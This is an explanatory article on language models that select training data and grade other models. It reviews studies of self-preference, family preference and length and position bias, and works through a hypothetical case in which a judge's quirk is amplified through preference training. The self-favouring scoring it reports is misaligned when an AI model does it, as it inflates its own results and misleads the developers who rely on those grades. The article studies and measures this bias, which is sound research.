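# Language models selecting their own training data and evaluators: self-preference and model-graded filtering

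## How language models came to choose training data and grade results

Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting the next word over an enormous body of text. In the models' early years, people did most of the selecting that shaped them. Engineers wrote the rules for which web pages to keep for training, hired raters wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and testers compared the finished systems. Language models now do much of this work. Researchers call a model that scores answers, or picks the better of two, a judge.

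The judge often belongs to the same family as the model whose data or answers it scores, meaning one developer's line of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Judges have preferences, in the sense only of regularities in their scores. One may score long answers higher, and another may favour answers that resemble its own. If a judge's preference influences what the next model trains on and which of its answers earn a reward, that model may learn to write answers that fit the preference. If the same judge then grades the model, the preference may also raise its published score.

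### Four points of selection

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a documentation form on which users of language-model judges record whether they use the judge for data, training or evaluation. The data heading covers two rather different jobs, so a model can select at four points.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a new model is trained on trillions of words, mostly from the web. Developers discard a large part of the text they collect. To decide what to keep, they can have a language model rate a sample of pages, for instance by how much a student would learn from them. They then train a quality classifier, a much smaller model that costs less to run, to reproduce those ratings. The classifier scores the remaining billions of pages, and only those with high scores are used for pretraining.

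A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate word by word. An existing model can write those answers, in which case it is called the generator and the new model is called the student. An existing model can also select the best answers from a set that has already been written.

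Imitation shows the student only what to copy, while preference training also shows it what to avoid. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a judge or a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the student. In reinforcement learning from a judge's scores, the student writes an answer, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent before the student writes again. Developers often replace the judge with a reward model, which outputs only a score. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but in reinforcement learning the judge must keep scoring new kinds of answers as the student changes, and those answers may come to exploit weaknesses in the judge that nobody had foreseen.

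Models are also graded on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing them. A simple program can check a task that has one right answer, but an essay or a piece of advice needs a judge. That judge may well be one of the models being compared. For example, *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its panel of judges and also ranks all three. Grading doesn't change the model itself, but developers use the results to decide which version to release and which training recipe to repeat.

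The choice of judge matters at each of these points. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that they rewarded different things. Three favoured longer answers, and the fourth showed no such preference.

### The model judge since MT-Bench

Model judging took its present form in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that users clearly preferred the new chat assistants to the base models they were built on, but standard tests barely distinguished the two, and asking people was slow and expensive. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Others had already used models as judges, as had the same team in a blog post, but nobody had systematically checked the grades against human votes. In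 the month the paper appeared, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the organisation behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, put GPT-4's grades alongside results from 42,000 human votes in one public table.

The paper also established the usual formats. In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-score judging, it gives one answer a number. Pairwise judging picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Rubric judging adds written criteria. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rubric, with a scale from 0 to 5, a description for each band, and a threshold of 4.0 for accepting the answer.

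GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while two human experts agreed with each other on 81%. Both figures exclude ties and verdicts that flipped when the order of the two answers was swapped. When flipped verdicts are counted as ties and all ties are included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and experts and 63% between experts, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 has had many successors, so these figures are dated, but agreement with humans is still used to justify having models act as judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) puts perceived agreement with humans first among the reasons the method spread, ahead of speed and low cost.

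Agreement with human votes is weaker evidence of a judge's quality than it looks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built predictors that used only the surface form of the two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge can therefore agree with people quite often without detecting what makes an answer good. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one model. Suppose people split evenly between two models and a judge disagrees with them in 15% of comparisons. If those disagreements favour each model equally often, the result is still a draw, but if they all favour the same model, that model wins by 65 to 35. The agreement rate is 85% in both cases.

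Model grading is clearly cheaper than human annotation. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 17.1% used a model judge, and 3.1% used it as the only measure. Models wrote at least some of the test questions in 31.2%. The reviewers themselves used GPT-4o mini to screen the candidate papers. Model judges were more common among companies that run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 52% of respondents reported using model judges and 74% reported human checks, but only 31 people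 answered that question. The survey of multilingual judging counts 650 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics whose titles or abstracts match its search terms. The count is loose, since two of the papers read by hand had matched because the surname Fillmore contains the letters "llm".

Position bias and length bias can both be mistaken for a judge favouring its own model family. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, usually the first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four model families the same pairs in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. The standard precaution is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie. Length bias is a preference for the longer answer regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the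 answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges favoured longer answers, a Claude judge favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A judge that prefers longer answers will appear to favour its own family if that family's models tend to write them.

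### One family through a full cycle

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model called Alder 1, which is about to help build Alder 2. Alder 1's one quirk as a judge is that it gives slightly higher marks to text that opens by announcing what it will cover, even though the announcement doesn't affect the text's quality. All the numbers below are invented.

Alder 1 first rates a sample of web pages, and a quality classifier learns from the ratings. If one page in ten opens with an announcement, and the filter keeps 20% of those pages but only 10% of the others, the share of such pages in the training text rises from 10% to about 18%. This requires Alder 1 to favor announcements when it rates web pages as well as chat answers, and the small classifier to learn that preference despite stronger signals in the ratings. To matter later, the effect must also survive fine-tuning, which can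 overwrite much of a model's style. If the developer also let Alder 1 write the fine-tuning answers, the student model would copy the announcements directly, provided that Alder 1 writes in the style it rates highly.

Next, Alder 1 rates Alder 2's answers during training. Given two equally good answers, it picks the one with the announcement 55 times in 100. DPO can magnify this small preference. The method has a setting, β, that controls how closely the student must stay to its frozen copy. When training reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of an announced opening over a plain one grow by a factor of (0.55/0.45) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the factor is about 7.4, so a student that used to open half its answers with an announcement would do so in 88% of them. Real training does not reach that optimum exactly, so the actual increase may differ. For the preference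 to grow this way, Alder 2 must already produce both kinds of answer, since a judge cannot select among identical openings. The preference must also point the same way from prompt to prompt, and no stronger signal, such as human labels or a check for correct answers, can counteract it.

Finally, Alder 1 grades Alder 2 against a rival, Birch, whose answers are equally good but open with an announcement only one time in ten. With the same 55-to-45 lean, Alder 2 wins about 54% of the comparisons, when it should win 50%. This distortion is modest compared with the change in style, but it could still change Alder 2's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

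The published score is wrong at this point, but the preference for announcements has not yet spread further. It reaches Alder 3 only if the developer acts on the result, for example by repeating the recipe that seemed to win or by using Alder 2 as the judge. Using Alder 2 as the judge passes the preference on only if Alder 2 also gives higher marks to announcements in others' work. It may not, because a model can learn to write in a style without learning to reward it. If Alder 2 learns only to write announcements, nothing sustains the cycle after one generation.

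### Own text, family text and machine text

Alder 1's quirk had nothing to do with who wrote the text. Three narrower leanings do, and experiments often run them together.

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own text more than the quality warrants. In a possible early case, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate on MT-Bench 10% higher than human voters did, but Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to call this a bias.

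A judge shows family preference when it gives extra support to text by other models of the same family, and it can do this without favouring its own text. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges against human labels, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the answers of its older relative Llama 3 70B by 5.3 points more than the human labels justified, after subtracting the same excess among six control judges. It marked down its own answers by 3.2 points.

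A shared taste for machine text is a preference, common to many models, for model-written over human-written text, regardless of which model wrote it. Suppose a newspaper asks three judge models from unrelated developers, one of them a Qwen model, to choose between a journalist's summary and one written by Qwen. Human readers split evenly, but all three judges pick the Qwen summary. The Qwen judge's choice alone would look like a preference for its own family's writing, but the other two judges made the same choice. A study needs judges from unrelated developers to tell these two preferences apart.

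None of the three is present merely because a judge gives high marks to its own side. If a model writes the best answers, an honest judge will say so even when the judge is that very model. Awuni and colleagues show how badly the obvious measurement can go wrong here. Write P(j, c) for the share of support that judge family j gives to candidate family c. In their balanced design,

P(j, c) = 1/2 + b(c) + g(j, c),

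where b is the candidate's general strength with all the judges and g is whatever this judge adds or takes away for this candidate in particular. Family preference is g for a judge and its own family. The natural test sets a judge's support for its own family against its support for the other three, and works out at 4/3 × (b + g), so that strength and favouritism end up in a single number. By this test Qwen, the strongest family of the four, looked heavily biased at 0.160, and Yi, the weakest, looked impartial at −0.004. The corrected test holds the candidate fixed and changes the judge: do Qwen's answers fare better before a Qwen judge than before the others? The b term cancels and leaves 4/3 × g. Both families then come out at 0.076.

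Comparing judges with one another does not show which of them is right, because a Qwen judge might be better at seeing real merits in Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore also checked their result against human labels. Yang and colleagues instead compare only answers of equal quality. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equal if their scores are within 0.25 of each other. Self-preference is then how much more often a judge picks its own answer from these pairs than a baseline without its own answers would predict. Three human experts grouped deliberately difficult answers by quality and agreed with the automatic sorting on 79.8% of pairs. Because models set the standard of quality, any bias that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro share with the judge under test counts as quality, so the method misses it.

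## Judges scoring their own answers

A judge may pick its own answer over another model's because the answer is better, because something in the text marks it as the judge's own, because it uses a familiar kind of wording, or because the judge cannot tell which answer is better and guesses. The first experiments on self-preference did not separate these explanations, and later ones traced most of the measured effect to ordinary judging errors. A smaller bias remains in some large models, and its cause is unresolved.

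### Recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The paper uses "recognise" to mean only that a model can tell its own text from text by others, and does not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

The experiment used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised the same articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. Each model then read an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and had to say either which summary it preferred or which it had written. The score for each question is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means that it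 gave the two summaries equal probability on average.

GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN. The two weaker models mostly stayed close to 0.5, though GPT-3.5 disfavored its own CNN summaries (0.43). Llama 2's average near 0.5 is not very informative, because the model reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the summaries switched places. Nobody had rated the quality of the summaries, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own because they were the best. Panickssery and colleagues partly addressed this by adding together the preference scores of two models that compared their summaries. The scores should add up to 1 if both models track quality, but the sums were higher, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary and they could not both be right.

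To test whether self-recognition drives self-preference, the researchers changed how well models recognised their own summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on summary pairs from 500 XSUM articles, with its own summary as the correct choice, and its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90. Its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90, though it had not been trained to judge which summary was better. The effect carried over to CNN articles, where recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and preference from 0.43 to 0.75. When the researchers plotted the two scores for all their fine-tuned models, the points lay close to a straight line.

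The training itself might have produced this pattern. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated choices, such as picking the longer summary, picking the one with more vowels, or always answering "1". Some of this training lowered self-recognition. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN summary fell to 0.17 on self-recognition and 0.19 on self-preference, at the bottom end of the same line. The researchers also checked that fine-tuning had not simply improved the models' writing. Excluding runs that damaged the writing, judges gave the new summaries an average score of 0.46 against the old ones, a slight disadvantage.

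The length result can also count against recognition as the cause. For both questions, the model sees an article and two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it for either question, and its two scores will then match even if it can't recognise its own summaries. Carrying answers over from one question to the other could also explain why training on recognition changed preference. Llama 2 also fits the line relating recognition to preference less well than GPT-3.5 does. After the length training on XSUM, it scored 0.54 for recognition on CNN and 0.80 for preference. Panickssery and colleagues claimed only initial evidence of a causal link and named the lack of a control for quality as a limitation.

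### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, brought in human judgments. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with answers from two models and a person's vote between them, and had eight of the models that had written the answers act as judges. Their measure borrows from research on fairness in classifiers:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one).

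A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own answer or the other model's. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 comparisons where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.5%). The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open chat models, came next, while three others scored below zero, meaning they tended to undervalue their own answers.

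One of the disagreements shows what such a bias can consist of. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that a language model cannot see the user's surroundings before giving the list, while GPT-3.5 gave the list immediately. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, while the human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's.

Wataoka and colleagues then investigated what the judges were responding to. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of one). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low for text that the model predicts easily, which usually includes the model's own. The researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' verdicts with people's. Four of the six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given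 difference in perplexity, most judges chose the more predictable answer about equally often whether or not the pair included their own answer.

If familiarity explains self-preference, a judge does not need to recognise its own text. It would overrate any text it finds predictable, including its own, so answers from similar models should also benefit. The familiarity and self-recognition explanations are compatible, since a model might recognise its own text by how predictable it is, but familiarity is the simpler explanation.

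The evidence that familiarity explains self-preference has gaps. OpenAI did not make perplexities available for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the analysis omits the judge with by far the largest bias. One of the four judges that overrated predictable text, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, was also among the three that undervalued their own answers, so a judge can favour familiar text without favouring its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 as judges and found the same preference for predictable text, but the Arena data contained no answers by these models, so it cannot show whether they favour their own. The result is also a correlation, since the experiment did not vary a text's perplexity while holding its quality fixed.

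### Questions with a right answer

A judge that disagrees with human votes isn't necessarily wrong, because those votes are a matter of taste. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used tasks where a program can check the answer: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU), and programming exercises marked by running the code (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers is correct, a judge's choice of its own answer can be marked right or wrong.

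Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tasks) and were also better judges (0.71 to 0.90). On the mathematics problems where only one answer was correct, the largest Qwen model was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that strong models prefer themselves mostly for good reason.

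The 96.6% is weak evidence of good judging, because a high figure can come from good problem-solving alone. Suppose a model is correct in 95% of the comparisons where it and its rival disagree on the answer. A judge that always picked this model's answer, without reading either, would be right 95% of the time.

When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often. Chen and colleagues called this harmful self-preference and reduced it by having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. Models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates.

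A judge may wrongly choose its own answer because it misunderstands the problem, not because it favours itself. If it arrives at 12 by mistake, it will probably accept 12 from any other source too. The problems a judge gets wrong are also likely to be the ones on which it cannot mark other people's work. An 86% rate of choosing its own errors could therefore come from either self-preference or misunderstanding, and this experiment had no comparison that could distinguish them.

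### Separating favouritism from bad judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, supplied that comparison. They began by splitting the bias into its parts. Let accuracy be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is the better one, according to some standard outside the judge. The judge's overall support for itself is then a weighted average of its support for its better answers and its support for its inferior ones:

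support = accuracy × (support for own better answers) + (1 − accuracy) × (support for own inferior answers).

Bias is the amount by which this support exceeds accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (support for own inferior answers) − accuracy × (1 − support for own better answers).

The first product measures the judge's unearned support for its own answers, and the second measures the support it wrongly withholds from them. For example, a judge might have the better answer in 60% of comparisons, and support its own answer with probability 0.9 when it is better and 0.3 when it is inferior. The unearned support is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the withheld support is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the bias is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. The judge gives its own answers 66% of the support, although they are better in only 60% of comparisons. If it supported its better answers with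 probability 0.8 instead, the bias would be zero, but it would still support its inferior answers as often as before. Because an overall bias of zero can hide many wrong verdicts, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on support for inferior answers.

Applied to GPT-4's result from Chatbot Arena, the formula gives a bias of 2.3 points. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of the comparisons that Wataoka and colleagues counted, and GPT-4 as judge preferred it in 89.9%. The difference is 7.1 points of unearned credit minus 4.8 of overlooked merit. The same counts gave 0.520 on the other measure because it weighs the 278 comparisons that GPT-4 lost as heavily as the 1,960 that it won. Both numbers are correct, but the small one matters more for a leaderboard on which GPT-4 nearly always wins anyway, while the large one better shows the danger in a contest between close rivals.

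Neither of them separates favouritism from guessing. A judge that chose at random would pick its own inferior answers half the time, which would usually be read as heavy bias. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's inferior answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent. On a mathematics problem, for example, the judge first compares its own wrong solution with a correct one, and then compares another model's wrong solution with the same correct one. The second comparison is as hard as the first but doesn't involve the judge's own answer. Self-preference is the probability that the judge picks the inferior answer in the first comparison minus the probability that it does so in the second. Where several models had failed on the same item, the researchers averaged over them, and they used a paired t-test to check whether the difference was greater than zero.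 The correction by Awuni and colleagues does the opposite, keeping the candidate and changing the judge.

They applied the control to experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and two other groups, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The introduction and conclusion both support this reading of the 89.6%, but the abstract applies the figure to the half of the results that stay significant, which would mean nearly the opposite.

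The rows below, from Roytburg and colleagues, show how much the judges differed. AlpacaEval contains open-ended user requests, and the CNN row uses news summaries like those Panickssery and colleagues studied. The first two columns of numbers give the average probability that the judge assigned to the inferior answer. The control column is calculated by subtraction from the other two.

| Judge | Task | Own inferior answer (%) | Another model's inferior answer (%) | Difference (points) | Significant at 5% |
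|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlpacaEval | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 | yes |
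| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | no |
| GPT-4 | CNN | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | no |

The control reverses the order of the Qwen judges on AlpacaEval, where the raw figures make the smallest model look the most biased and the 32-billion-parameter model the least. The smallest model's verdicts are close to random whoever wrote the answer, so they favour no one. Larger judges reject inferior answers more reliably, but they improve more on other models' answers than on their own, which creates a gap between the two. The 7B figure pools five opponents. Against Llama 3.1 70B alone, the opponent that the other five sizes faced, it is 3.3, which fits the same progression.

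On MMLU the gap also widens steadily for Qwen, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The pattern is less consistent on other tasks. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen shows a gap of only 0.5 points on the programming tasks, and no Llama judge shows a gap on MATH500. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point gap on MATH500 is based on only 20 wrong answers. Larger Qwen2.5 judges favour themselves more on several tasks, as do some large judges from other families, but the figures don't show that larger models do so in general.

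The figures also don't establish that the surplus is favouritism. The control matches answers that lost to the same opponent, but those answers may not be equally bad. A strong model's losing answer may be nearly right and a weaker model's hopeless, in which case a fair judge would rate the strong model's answer higher. Two of the paper's checks address this, with different results for Qwen2.5-32B, whose average difference on the three checkable tasks was 11.6 points in that analysis. When Roytburg and colleagues used only control answers that had reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, the difference was 11.8. When they used only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, it fell to 3.9, with a standard error of about the same size. The first result suggests that something in the judge's own working leads it to favour its answer even when the conclusions are identical. The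 second leaves open the possibility that the difference arose because the control answers were worse.

No program can check answers on AlpacaEval, so a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 decided which answer was better. The results therefore inherit any bias that these three models share. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether a judge favours itself in particular or its family, because models from the judge's family could supply control answers, although leaving them out barely changed the results.

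The evidence for self-preference was weakest on the summaries that started this line of research. With other models' inferior summaries as a control, GPT-4 showed no favour to itself, giving its own inferior summaries less support than the control summaries on both CNN and XSUM. These results call for some caution because the control summaries came from newer systems such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B and may have been better than GPT-4's. In addition, GPT-5, a later model from the same developer as GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior.

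The paper's averages also need care, because a judge whose difference turns negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. The average reduction on MATH500 is 98.8%, but Qwen2.5-72B's measured bias fell by only 63% on that benchmark, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell by 47% on AlpacaEval. For someone choosing a judge, that judge's result on a similar task is more useful than the 89.6% figure.

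The control also weakens the case for the remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed. When judges reasoned before the verdict, the corrected self-preference fell for some and rose for others. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B showed 18.4 points of it with reasoning and none without, though the two figures come from different numbers of wrong answers (122 and 28). On MMLU, it disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning may well make a judge more accurate without making it impartial.

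Roytburg and colleagues also measured how undecided the judges were, using the entropy of the vote, which is highest when the judge puts equal probability on both answers. A judge's entropy when evaluating its own inferior answers correlated at 0.85 with its entropy on the control answers. This would be expected if most of these verdicts depended on the difficulty of the item and little on who wrote the answer.

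### Telling the judge who wrote the text

In all these comparisons, the judge may have inferred who wrote each text but was not told. Panickssery and colleagues had already tested the effect of naming the source after each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's score for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with the names swapped, so its preference followed the label. On CNN, the swap lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset. The test did not show whether GPT-4 favoured itself or a name with a good reputation.

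Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both the models' names and their own wording from what the judges saw. They gave ten models, eight of them released in 2026, a pool of 200 ready-made sentences that each described a story element, and asked them to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, and the judges then rated the lists. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a list in 50.7% of cases, against 10% by chance.

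In the blind part of the experiment, every judge scored all 300 lists from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten gave their own lists higher averages, Kimi K2.6 by more than a point, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's lists highly too. The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's lists. With all ten judges, the estimated self-preference was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost everything one of two adjacent scores, it was 0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was not significant either, though individual judges' effects varied a good deal.

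Chae and colleagues read the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should have been the most familiar to it. This goes a little too far, because Wataoka and colleagues measured the predictability of wording, and here the wording did not vary. The result shows that judges do not reward their own selection habits, but it does not rule out that the same models overrate their own prose.

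In the part with labels, the researchers used 40 pairs of lists per judge. Each pair had one list by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored almost equally in blind scoring. The judge then scored each list twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so each label was true half the time. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the first label. The list's actual author made a difference of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lists labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false.

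All ten judges scored lists higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for lists labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for lists labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by more when the label named another model.

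A judge's scores therefore depend on what it is told about authorship as well as on the text. It is less certain how far this extends beyond lists of story elements. In a second test, the same judges scored 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it did not simply add a fixed bonus. Nobody checked either set of ratings against human opinion, so the experiment does not show which label makes the scores more accurate.

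Most benchmarks hide the author from the judge, so this effect should not affect their scores. It matters when a developer's set-up reveals authorship by design, as in self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own draft. An obvious precaution is to avoid identifying the author in the prompt, but Chae and colleagues did not test whether this is enough when style still reveals the author.

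## Whether judges favour their own family or all machine-written text

To distinguish family preference from a general preference for machine-written text, researchers need a crossed experiment, in which every judge rates every writer, so that they can compare different judges on the same text. Two such experiments appear to disagree. In one, judges from four model families all gave extra support to models from their own family. In the other, five models much preferred machine-written text to human-written text but showed no clear extra preference for their own.

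### Four families judging one another

In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues described a panel of four model families, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, which gives six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family then compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. If a judge's choice changed with the order, each answer got half a win. No judge rated its own answers, so any favouritism was towards another model in its family. The researchers also tried a fifth family, Falcon, but left it out of the main results under criteria they had set before calculating any preferences. Falcon's judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time, and Falcon's answers received very little support.

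The table shows the share of available support that each family received. The "Same judge" and "Apparent bias" columns are calculated from Awuni and colleagues' figures, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Family | From its own family's judge | Same judge, average for the other three families | Apparent bias | Average from the other three judges | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
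| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 of the support, while the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges, which are from other families, gave them 0.544 on average. Only the difference of 0.076 is particular to the Qwen judge. The gap between the Qwen judge's support for Qwen and its support for the other families overstates its favouritism. Each comparison has one point to share out, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5, and the Qwen judge's support for the other three must average 0.460. The resulting gap of 0.160 includes a preference for Qwen's answers that the other judges share.

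For a weak family, the apparent bias understates how much a judge favours its own family. The Yi judge looks impartial because it gave Yi's answers just under half its support, but the other judges gave them only 0.421 of theirs. Llama and Gemma have almost the same apparent bias, yet Gemma's corrected lift is more than twice Llama's. Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's ability from the wins and losses. Across the four families, the correlation between ability and bias is 0.95 before the correction and −0.24 after it. Four points are few for a correlation, but the algebra shows why the apparent bias has to follow ability.

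In the earlier formula, b is a family's strength and g is the extra support it gets from its own judge. The uncorrected measure equals 4/3 × (b + g), and the corrected lift equals 4/3 × g. The factor of 4/3 arises because a judge's extra support for its own family reduces its support for each of the other three by a third of that amount, on average. For Qwen, strength accounts for 0.084 of the uncorrected 0.160.

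The average corrected lift was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The lifts for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and each was statistically significant. The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis that the researchers tried, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Excluding Qwen's judge reduces the average lift to 3.7 points. When the researchers shuffled the family labels, the real lift exceeded 96.2% of the shuffled ones (p = 0.038). Four families allow only 24 ways to match judges to writers, so this kind of test can hardly give stronger evidence.

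Position bias probably hides part of the effect. The Gemma judge changed its choice with the order in 78.8% of pairs. Indecision alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The rate fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. Each reversal counts as a tie, so any family preference on that pair is lost. On pairs where the judges named the same winner in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points, but this isn't a corrected estimate of the same quantity because Qwen contributes far more of those pairs than Gemma.

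### Quality, familiarity and the choice of panel

To check whether related judges were only detecting real merits, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers in language processing compare 400 pairs without knowing their source. They excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance, partly because that person's choices barely matched the others'. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.482 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because this agreement is only moderate, their labels are a noisy standard of quality.

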